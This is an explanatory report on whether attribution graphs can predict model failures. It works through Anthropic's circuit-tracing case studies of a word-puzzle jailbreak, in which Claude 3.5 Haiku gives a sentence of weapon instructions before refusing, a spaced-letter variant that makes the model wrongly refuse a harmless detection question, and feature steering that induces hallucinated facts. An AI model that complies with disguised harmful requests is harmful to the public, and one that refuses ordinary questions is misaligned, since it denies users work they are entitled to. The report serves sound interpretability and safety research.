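# Can attribution graphs predict jailbreaks and hallucinations?

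## What is an attribution graph, and what would count as predicting a failure?

An attribution graph is a partial map of the internal steps a language model takes to produce one piece of its output on one prompt. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

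Two of their case studies concern failures that matter for safety. One is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The other is hallucination, or confabulation, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. In both, the researchers started from a failure they had already observed and traced its causes. People who deploy models would like to be warned of failures that nobody has seen yet, which is harder. Whether attribution graphs can provide that warning depends on how researchers build them and on what counts as a prediction.

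### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and produces its reply one token at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to a later word that depends on it. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the vector, so it is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

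Because everything is a sum, we can ask how much each earlier part contributed to a later one. But most neurons respond to many unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A reader would therefore learn very little from a list of the neurons behind an answer.

### From transcoder to replacement model

So researchers first swap the neurons for units that a person can read. A transcoder is a second, much wider network trained to imitate an MLP layer: given the same input it must produce nearly the same output, with only a few of its units active at a time. Those units are the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out the basic version. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector fixes how strongly the feature responds: take its dot product with the layer's input,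 add a constant, and set any negative result to zero. The decoder vector is what the feature writes back, scaled by that response. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

(squared gap between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term rewards imitation. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features inactive, and λ sets how strongly the second term counts relative to the first. This training does not change the language model. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

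Many features match recognisable concepts. Dunefsky and colleagues randomly chose 50 features from one transcoder and mixed them with 50 from another method. They then read the text on which each feature fired most strongly, without knowing which method it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. One feature in the small model GPT-2 responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mainly Polish surnames. A person still has to label each feature, and the label is usually less precise than the behaviour it describes.

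A replacement model is the original model with a transcoder in place of every MLP. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested replacement models for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Their best version picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

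Half is not close enough for studying a particular output, so the researchers add corrections for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines the correction as the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's. Each correction goes into the graph as an error node. It can influence later nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each other position, and the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a manageable size. Both stay at the values they had when the original model read that prompt.

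The patched model is built to reproduce the original's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to add some of that missing explanation.

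### Edges, with numbers

An edge in the graph states how much one active node contributed directly to another. In the simple case, with one transcoder per layer and both features on the same token, the rule from Dunefsky and colleagues is:

edge = source activation × (source's decoder vector · target's encoder vector)

In this invented example, the residual stream has only three numbers. A "Dallas" feature in an early layer has activation 3 and decoder vector (0.5, 0.5, 0). A "Texas" feature in a later layer has encoder vector (1, 2, −1). The dot product is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0 = 1.5, so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Another active feature, with activation 2 and decoder vector (0, 0.1, 0.6), has a dot product of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and an edge of −0.8, so it reduces the input to "Texas". An error node that adds (0.2, 0, −0.1) to the stream contributes 0.3. If nothing else feeds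 the "Texas" feature, its total input is 4.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 4.0, and it fires. Without "Dallas", the total would be −0.5 and the "Texas" feature would be inactive.

Of the two factors in the rule, only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. On another prompt "Dallas" might fire at 1, and the edge would shrink to 1.5. The dot product would still be 1.5, because it depends only on the trained weights. That makes it appealing for prediction, since it carries over to prompts nobody has run, but it is noisy. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights in their 18-layer model connect features that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so a strong connection may never matter in practice.

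The graphs for Claude need a longer version of the rule. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the edge adds up its contributions from all the layers before the target. If the "Dallas" feature also wrote (0, 0.25, 0) one layer further on, that would add 0.5 to the dot product and bring the edge to 3 × 2.0 = 6. Source and target may also sit on different tokens, in which case the signal has to travel through attention. A matrix called the Jacobian accounts for that journey. It records how a small change in the stream at one position and layer shows up at another, with attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts held at the values they took on the prompt. Suppose that the only route runs through a single attention head which gives the "Dallas" token 40% of its attention and copies the vector unchanged. The original edge of 4.5 then becomes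 3 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8. In general:

edge = source activation × sum over layers of (decoder vector for that layer · Jacobian · target's encoder vector)

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the per-layer rule with and without the Jacobian. The first version reduces to the second when the Jacobian is the identity matrix.

Cross-layer features make attribution graphs shorter. In an ordinary transcoder graph for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, one path ran through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, each exciting the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. On a comparable prompt, average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model really does pass the signal along step by step, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

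### Pruning, grouping and the Dallas test

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then removes edges in a similar way. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Researchers choose the cutoff. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236, and the completeness score, which measures how much of the computation the graph accounts for, rose from 0.70 to 0.87.

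Researchers then group features that seem to do the same job into supernodes. They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Nearly every published diagram shows supernodes rather than single features.

The standard example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and both groups activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas"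 to "Austin", so the model appears to do both.

The graph describes the replacement model, so at this point it is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers raise, lower or remove feature activity in the original model and record what changes. They fixed their labels and groupings before they saw any results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. In a more demanding test, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, without changing the text about Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

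The Sacramento result is stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas", for a reason that Ameisen and colleagues explain. The experiment holds attention fixed and reuses the weights from which the edge was computed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph. Effects two or three steps later, or on the words the model produces, are uncertain. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The graph is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to which interventions will have large effects.

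Outside groups can now run such tests too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs, though their graphs still treat attention patterns as fixed.

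### Five grades of success

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether predicting a new fact supports a theory more than fitting a known one. In the early literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a consequence of a theory counted as a prediction if nobody had yet verified it when the theory was constructed, and as an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivists hold that successful predictions confirm a theory more strongly, though most of them accept that accommodations also provide some support.

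*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this contrast to interpretability. It requires a valid mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions. In its analogy, fitting existing data is like scoring well on a training set, and predicting new data is like scoring well on a test set. Jailbreaks and hallucinations need a finer distinction than old versus new data, because "new" may mean a new experiment on an old prompt, a new prompt, or a new kind of prompt. This report therefore uses five grades to separate these cases.

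Grade 1 is explaining a failure already seen. A researcher has the prompt and the bad output, computes the graph and uses it to explain the cause. The explanation is wrong if the features it names were inactive on that prompt, and it explains little if most of the influence on the output comes through error nodes. Both tests are easy to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams who analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and found seemingly valid mechanisms that contradict each other. The published graphs are also selected from a larger set of attempts, as Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

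Predicting the effect of an intervention is grade 2. The researcher says in advance how the output will change when a feature is turned up or down, and the claim fails if the output doesn't change or changes in some other way. The swap from Texas to California is an example. This is real prediction, and it rules out many appealing explanations. But the interventions are on the same prompt that produced the graph, so a researcher could predict all of them correctly and still have no idea what the model will do with the next prompt.

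Grade 3 means predicting that the model will fail on a newly written input, so the account has to apply beyond the prompt it was built from. Someone uses the account to write an input that nobody has run, states what will go wrong, and then runs it. If the model behaves well, the prediction was false. It also counts against the account if the model fails just as often on comparison inputs that should be safe by the same reasoning. Those comparisons are needed because anyone who tries enough strange prompts will find failures, with or without a theory. Since a model can give different replies to the same prompt, a careful prediction specifies how often it will fail over many runs.

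Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that a mechanism can be useful at grade 3 without passing grade 2. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and another that checks whether the brackets nest properly. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they differed in how they classified new strings on which the two rules disagree.

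The researchers could usually tell which models would follow the nesting rule by looking at attention on ordinary strings, where certain attention heads tracked nesting violations. Yet when they disabled heads of this sort, some turned out to have been suppressing the rule, so the pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it. This is limited evidence about large models, because the prediction was about which of 270 toy models would generalise in a given way, and there is no similar population of Claude models to compare. It does show that success with interventions and success with new inputs need separate evidence.

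Grade 4 is ranking unseen inputs of a familiar kind by risk. This requires less insight into any single prompt but more reliability across many. The tool is often a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input or output. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

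A claim at grade 4 fails if the AUROC on held-out inputs is near 0.5. It is also much less interesting if something simpler does as well, such as the model's own confidence in its answer, because looking inside the model then added nothing. When failures are rare, a good AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. If one prompt in a thousand leads to a failure, a detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts will raise about 62 false alarms for every correct one.

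Grade 5 requires doing the same on kinds of input absent from the data the researchers used to build the explanation or detector, such as a new family of jailbreaks or questions in a domain the training set did not cover. This is an out-of-distribution test. The claim fails if the ranking on these inputs is no better than guessing or the simple baseline. This grade comes closest to what a safety team needs, because attackers invent new methods and users ask about new things.

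Some evidence suggests that knowing the mechanism helps at this level. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when models would answer correctly on five tasks. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two bounds, and the researchers shifted the inputs by, for example, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method used internal variables that earlier work had shown to drive correct answers, and it improved average AUROC in the shifted settings by 13.84% over previous methods. However, the tasks had definite right answers and mechanisms that were already known, which made prediction easier than it is for jailbreaks, and the study did not use attribution graphs.

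### Before or after the answer

Whatever the grade, a prediction has to be recorded before the answer exists. It can be based on the prompt and the model's state on reading it, or on the account alone before anyone has run the prompt. A detector that reads the finished answer, or the model's activations while it writes, may be useful for blocking output or calling in a human, but it detects a failure that is already under way or complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ranks prediction in advance as both harder and more desirable than monitoring. It also describes a more ambitious goal, a mathematical proof that a system will behave acceptably on every input in a given distribution. The paper judges this well beyond current methods for large general models, and none of the five grades requires it.

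A paper with "predict" in its title may describe a method that only detects failures. The best method of Huang and colleagues lets the model answer, then transplants the relevant internal variable into runs on other inputs that the model had handled correctly, and checks whether the same answer comes out. By the standard used here, that is detection because the model has already answered, however well the method copes with unfamiliar inputs. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written a word, can make a prediction in the full sense.

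## Why did the model start to comply before it refused?

The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced is a word puzzle. The initials of a few innocent words spell the name of a dangerous object, and the prompt asks the model to work out the name and explain how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the name, gave one sentence of instructions, and then said that it could not go into detail. The graphs suggest that the features that normally lead to a refusal stayed mostly inactive until the model had restated the request in its own words. The model may therefore not have knowingly chosen to help and then changed its mind, even though the transcript alone might give that impression.

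*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, counts a reply as compliance if any substantial part of it directly helps with the unsafe request, even if the reply also contains a refusal. By that rule, a reply that refuses late can still be a failure, so the delay needs explaining.

### The usual path to a refusal

When a user asks directly how to make the object, Haiku refuses at once. Its refusals very often start with "I", so the researchers treated that first token as a stand-in for the decision to refuse and traced its causes. In the graph, the object's name activates features for the object and for weapons in general. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making the object, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, along with others that mark the text as a human's request to an assistant, activate harmful-request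 and refusal features, which make "I" more likely.

The most important features for what follows are the ones for making the object. They depend on two pieces of information, the topic and the act, and the direct question gives both in one short sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar path on a milder prompt, which asks for an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that release a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the pair. In the graph, the product names activate features for the danger of mixing them. These lead to harmful-request features, then to features for an assistant refusing, and then to features that promote "I".

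When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because its reply named both products and the researchers had suppressed nothing on those new words. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the model stopped refusing but still had the information about the gas, and it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. Suppressing the features for human–assistant dialogue also produced an immediate warning. In the graph, the assistant and refusal features normally inhibit a separate group of features for warning the user, which may explain this last result. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training the model to give a standard apology created this inhibition.

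So the model can represent a danger without refusing, and the link between the two is something that a jailbreak could break.

### Two hundred harmful prompts

Two prompts are little evidence for a general account. To see whether the same features recur, Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, whose base set has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. They ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen had a consistent influence when the model refused, and these features were strongly connected to one another.

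The researchers measured those connections with prompt-independent weights, corrected to discount pairs of features that never fire together:

corrected weight = raw weight × (average of source activation × target activation) ÷ (average target activation)

The averages run over a large sample of text. Suppose the raw weight is 2 and the target fires on one token in a hundred, with activation 1. If the source has activation 3 on that same token, the average product is 0.03, the average target activation is 0.01, and the corrected weight is 2 × (0.03 / 0.01) = 6. If the source fires only on other tokens, the corrected weight is zero. This correction removes a lot of noise, but it also understates some connections that matter for jailbreaks. A feature that reliably switches refusal off will seldom be active at the same time as the refusal features, so the correction will make its connection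 to them look weak.

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These specific features fire mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, while the general features fire mostly in conversations between a human and an assistant. The researchers propose that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning, the later stage that turns it into an assistant, connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal.

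Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, which is suggestive evidence for this at best. A transcoder trained without conversations has little chance to learn a feature for refusing in one, even if the language model has such a feature.

The decoder vectors of the refusal features fall into several loose groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether it is best seen as a funnel, with many specific harms feeding into a few general features, and whether researchers could sort jailbreaks by the level of the funnel at which they interfere. On their account, the word puzzle interferes early, before the model has combined the topic with the act. The evidence for this account of the jailbreak is thinner than the evidence for the ordinary refusal path, since it comes from one prompt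 and a few variants rather than 200 prompts.

### Spelling the name without the concept

The model begins its response to the puzzle with the object's name. In the graph for that token, each word of the puzzle combines with features for taking initials, and each combination promotes a letter or two in a certain position. These operations run in parallel and meet only at the output, where together they favour the right word. The graph contains no earlier step that represents the concept of the object.

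A feature's absence from a graph is weak evidence, because the transcoder misses some of what the model computes. But the model's spelling also suggests that it was assembling letters rather than retrieving a familiar name as a whole. It almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it went on to misspell the name. In the graph, the features for one of the letters did not push towards the correct word.

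On this account, nothing activated the harmful-request features when the reply began, because the model's representation of the text did not yet include the dangerous topic. The prompt contained a request to make something and a set of harmless words.

### Why the written name was not enough

The explanation so far can't account for the rest of the sentence, because once the model has written the name, it computes the next token from text that includes the name. Features for the object become active at this point, and so do features for a request for instructions, which come from the prompt. Yet the model continues with "To make a" and the object's name.

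In the graph for "To", the request features activate features for giving instructions, including some normally associated with recipes. Without its object, the request is worded like a cooking question. The model produces the next few tokens mainly by copying earlier text and following simple grammar, and the researchers found no strong path towards refusal in any of those graphs.

They then looked for features on the written name that might be related to refusal. Two plausible candidates were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request. A few others were active earlier in the text. One responded to the words asking how to make the thing. Its strongest examples elsewhere concern weapons, but it also responds to making other things. Two more were active just before the reply began, at around 2% of their level on the direct request.

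Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had both the object in its reply and the request in the prompt, but that its attention heads had not combined them. The features for making the object became active only after the model had written out the full request, which put the object next to the act of making it. The graphs could not confirm this inference, because they contain only active features and so cannot show why a feature was inactive.

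The researchers tested the idea by changing the model's activations. Normally, the model continues with "To" 87% of the time after the name, and the harmful-request features are at 3% of their level on the direct request. The researchers switched on, at the name, one of the features for making the object, at ten times the activation it would have a few words later. The harmful-request features rose to 70% of their level on the direct request, the probability of "I" rose to 85%, and the model refused immediately.

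They also tried raising features that respond to the object's name in general, over a wide range of strengths. Even at a multiplier of 50, the harmful-request features reached only 22%, and the probability of an immediate refusal rose from negligible to 6%. Refusal never became the most likely next step, although in one sample the model restated the request and then refused straight away, without giving any instructions.

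The comparison is more convincing than either result alone, because if any large disturbance related to weapons could trigger a refusal, the general features should have done so too. But ten times a feature's usual activation is far outside its normal range. When both features for making the object fired naturally a few tokens later, at about 80% of their level on the direct request, the model usually kept complying. The experiment therefore shows that a strong enough signal can produce a refusal at this position, but it is less clear whether a signal of ordinary strength would have been enough. The intervention also worked only when the researchers let attention patterns change in response, so part of the effect depends on changes in attention that the graph leaves out.

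### From the restated request to the end of the sentence

After the model has restated the request, the features for making the object are active and so are the harmful-request features. If recognising the request were all that mattered, the model would refuse here. The probabilities that Lindsey and colleagues report do not climb steadily towards refusal:

| Point in the reply | Chance of turning to refusal |
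|---|---|
| After the object's name | Negligible |
| After the restated request | About 5% |
| After the first verb of the instructions | About 30% |
| While listing materials | Below 1% at the steps measured |
| At the end of the sentence | "However" 59%, "But" 12%, "I" 12% |

The 5% figure comes from the paper's text; its overview diagram gives 7%. In the 30% of cases where the model refuses after the first verb, it completes the phrase with something vague and adds that it will not give specifics, which keeps the sentence grammatical. Once it has named a specific material, it rarely refuses this way. The researchers checked each plausible alternative word by hand and found that the model was very likely to keep listing materials until the end of the sentence or clause.

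Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes a tension between grammatical coherence and safety, in which many features push the model to finish a sentence it has started, even after it has detected that it should refuse. The technical paper says only that the probabilities are broadly consistent with this idea.

The caution is justified because pressure from grammar would make the next word nearly certain, but so would familiarity, if the same materials often appear together in text. Grammar can require a noun after a verb without determining which noun. Lindsey and colleagues refer to self-consistency as well as grammar, and that broader description fits the numbers better but is less specific about the mechanism.

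When the researchers replaced one word of the puzzle with another that has the same initial, the model refused with high probability right after restating the request. The spelled name, the object and the request were all unchanged. The circuit as described does not explain why the choice of word should matter at that point, several tokens after the model has solved the puzzle. Someone who knew the circuit and saw the new prompt would have had no reason to expect an earlier refusal.

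### What the full stop does

The model starts to refuse once it finishes the sentence. In the graph for "However", the restated request activates the features for making the object, which activate the harmful-request features. These combine with "new sentence" features, which fire on the full stop, to promote "However". A separate group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes a direct refusal beginning with "I". This suggests that the model was ready to refuse and that starting a new sentence allowed it to.

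Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by holding the "new sentence" features at zero while the model computed the next token. They did this in two ways and got opposite results.

In one version, they froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, the probability of "I" rose to 81%, and the model refused directly. In the other version, they let attention respond to the change, and the model continued the instructions, with a 98% probability on "then" as the next word.

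The two results are consistent because a feature can influence later computation in two ways. It can add to the information that attention heads carry between tokens, or it can change which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing attention blocks the second kind of influence. In the frozen run, the heads still attended to the tokens the full stop had originally directed them to, so they still carried whatever information favoured refusal. Removing the "new sentence" features only removed the model's preference for "However", and the features promoting "I" took over. In the unfrozen run, the model recomputed where the heads attended without the signal that a sentence had ended, and the refusal disappeared.

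The graph, which holds attention fixed, correctly shows that the full stop affects how the refusal is worded, but it misses the more important effect, which is on whether the model refuses at all. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the key mechanism does not appear in their graphs and seems to depend on how attention patterns form. The experiment does not identify which attention heads are responsible or what they attend to.

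Kamath and colleagues later developed a method that breaks a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the method showed heads attending to features that mark the correct answer. The natural next step for the jailbreak would be a similar trace from the full stop back through the reply.

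If the end of a sentence helps bring on the refusal, as the unfrozen result at least suggests, removing sentence endings should delay it. The researchers also tried this.

### A refusal that took a different route

On this account, the model refuses when it represents the request as one for making the object. A month after the paper, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a prompt that doesn't fit this explanation. The prompt has the object's name with spaces between the letters instead of hiding them in a puzzle, and Haiku refuses it. They had expected this prompt to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, which would have made it a useful baseline.

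In its graph, the model joins the letters into the name, the name activates weapon features, and these lead to harmful-request features and then to "I". But the researchers found no features that seemed specific to making the object. They say this appears to contradict the paper's explanation, under which a model that recognises only the topic should continue.

The researchers looked for another cause and did not find one. One feature for the object's name promotes several harmful-request features, but it fires more strongly on an ordinary question about how to detect such an object, which Haiku answers. When they traced back from the other early harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes.

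In the graph, the word "make" had little influence, which suggested that changing it would not change the reply. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question, but Haiku still refused and replied as though the user had asked about creating the object. When they made the same change to the original word puzzle, Haiku gave a full and helpful answer. Spacing out the letters had therefore made the model more inclined to refuse than the direct wording did. The researchers confirmed this by asking a plain question about detection with the letters of the name spaced out.

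They also traced why the refusal mentioned creating the object, which the user hadn't asked about. The reply had already begun with words that signal a refusal, so the rest of the sentence had to name something worth refusing. When they strongly suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the reply mentioned detection instead, which was what the user had asked about. When they suppressed the features for saying the object's name, the reply named an unrelated activity that Claude also refuses to help with. The mistaken refusal continued for the same reason the jailbroken reply had, which was to keep the sentence consistent.

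Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Even so, the updates rule out a strong version of the account, in which the model can't refuse unless features for making the object are active. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which those features are one route to refusal and the word puzzle delays refusal by keeping them inactive. The weaker version is much less useful for judging a new prompt, because the model may refuse by a route nobody has identified. Chen and Lindsey suggest that spaced-out letters may resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

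## Why does the model invent facts about names it recognises?

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines some harmless questions because it lacks the information to answer them. In the jailbreak, the model complied because the features that lead to a refusal stayed mostly inactive. Lindsey and colleagues argue that in hallucination, by contrast, the model starts out inclined to say that it can't answer, and a familiar name removes that inclination even when the model doesn't have the fact it needs.

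Their circuit is closely related to features that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found four months earlier in smaller, open-weight models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). These features respond to whether a model knows a name. By adjusting them, Ferrando and colleagues could make a model decline questions about famous people or invent facts about people who don't exist.

### Features for known and unknown names

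Ferrando and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess some facts correctly about a name it does not know.

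The features came from sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders, except that they learn to reproduce the model's activations at a single point. The researchers recorded which features fired on the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

For example, a feature that fires on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones scores 0.6 for films. To find a feature that worked for more than one type of name, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. A feature that scores 0.5 on every type therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs. They also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best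 features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token they fired on. This suggests that the features don't only track how predictable the tokens are, even though famous names are easier to complete.

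The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not have known. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In the 9B model, the figures were 55% and 22%. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, as the researchers acknowledge, but the features clearly make mistakes in both directions.

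### What steering the features did

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used a method called steering, adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model read each question. They added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

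Without steering, the model declined some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, for all four types of entity. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still produce a hallucination. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when steered with this feature.

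The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is a very large change, and the effect did not grow smoothly with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, within the range they used for their main test, it called him a professional soccer player. At 600 it declined again, and at higher strengths its replies began to break down.

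The effects were weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all.

Two other findings suggest how the mechanism might work. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before fine-tuning taught it to decline, yet their features changed whether the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused an existing signal for familiarity. They also found that certain attention heads in later layers, which copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous. So the feature may affect whether the model can retrieve a fact as well as whether it tries to answer, though the evidence varies by model. The drop in attention was significantly larger than for a random feature in 9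 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama, but in only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues traced how such features connect to one another in Haiku, starting with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. When they gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without the format of a conversation, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". That is a sensible completion for a system that predicts text, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user in a conversation asked for a one-word answer to the same question, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

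In the graph for the start of that apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder against it. On other text, these "can't answer" features fire when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information. They get direct input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default.

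A group of unfamiliar-name features adds to this drive. They receive input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are active by default whenever a name appears. The label needs some caution because the researchers based it on the features' role in this circuit, and on other text the features fire on last names in general.

The next prompt was a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. An attribution graph normally leaves out inactive features, so to find out why the "can't answer" features were largely inactive here, the researchers looked specifically for the features they had found on the Batkin prompt. Both the "can't answer" group and the unfamiliar-name group were at 10% or less of their Batkin level. Features specific to Jordan suppressed the "can't answer" group, as did a group of known-entity and known-answer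 features, which fire when a user asks an assistant about something it is likely to know.

If this is right, changing any of the three groups should change the reply. Lindsey and colleagues tested each group on both prompts, at strengths of 5 to 20 times an ordinary activation:

| Name | Change to the model | Most likely first token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", starting a refusal (99.7%) |
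| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed, 10× | Chess (39%) |
| Batkin | Known-answer raised, 5× | Chess (51%) |
| Batkin | Unfamiliar-name suppressed, 20× | Chess (88%) |
| Jordan | None | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" raised, 20× | "I", starting a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | Known-answer suppressed, 20× | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar-name raised, 20× | Basketball (99%) |

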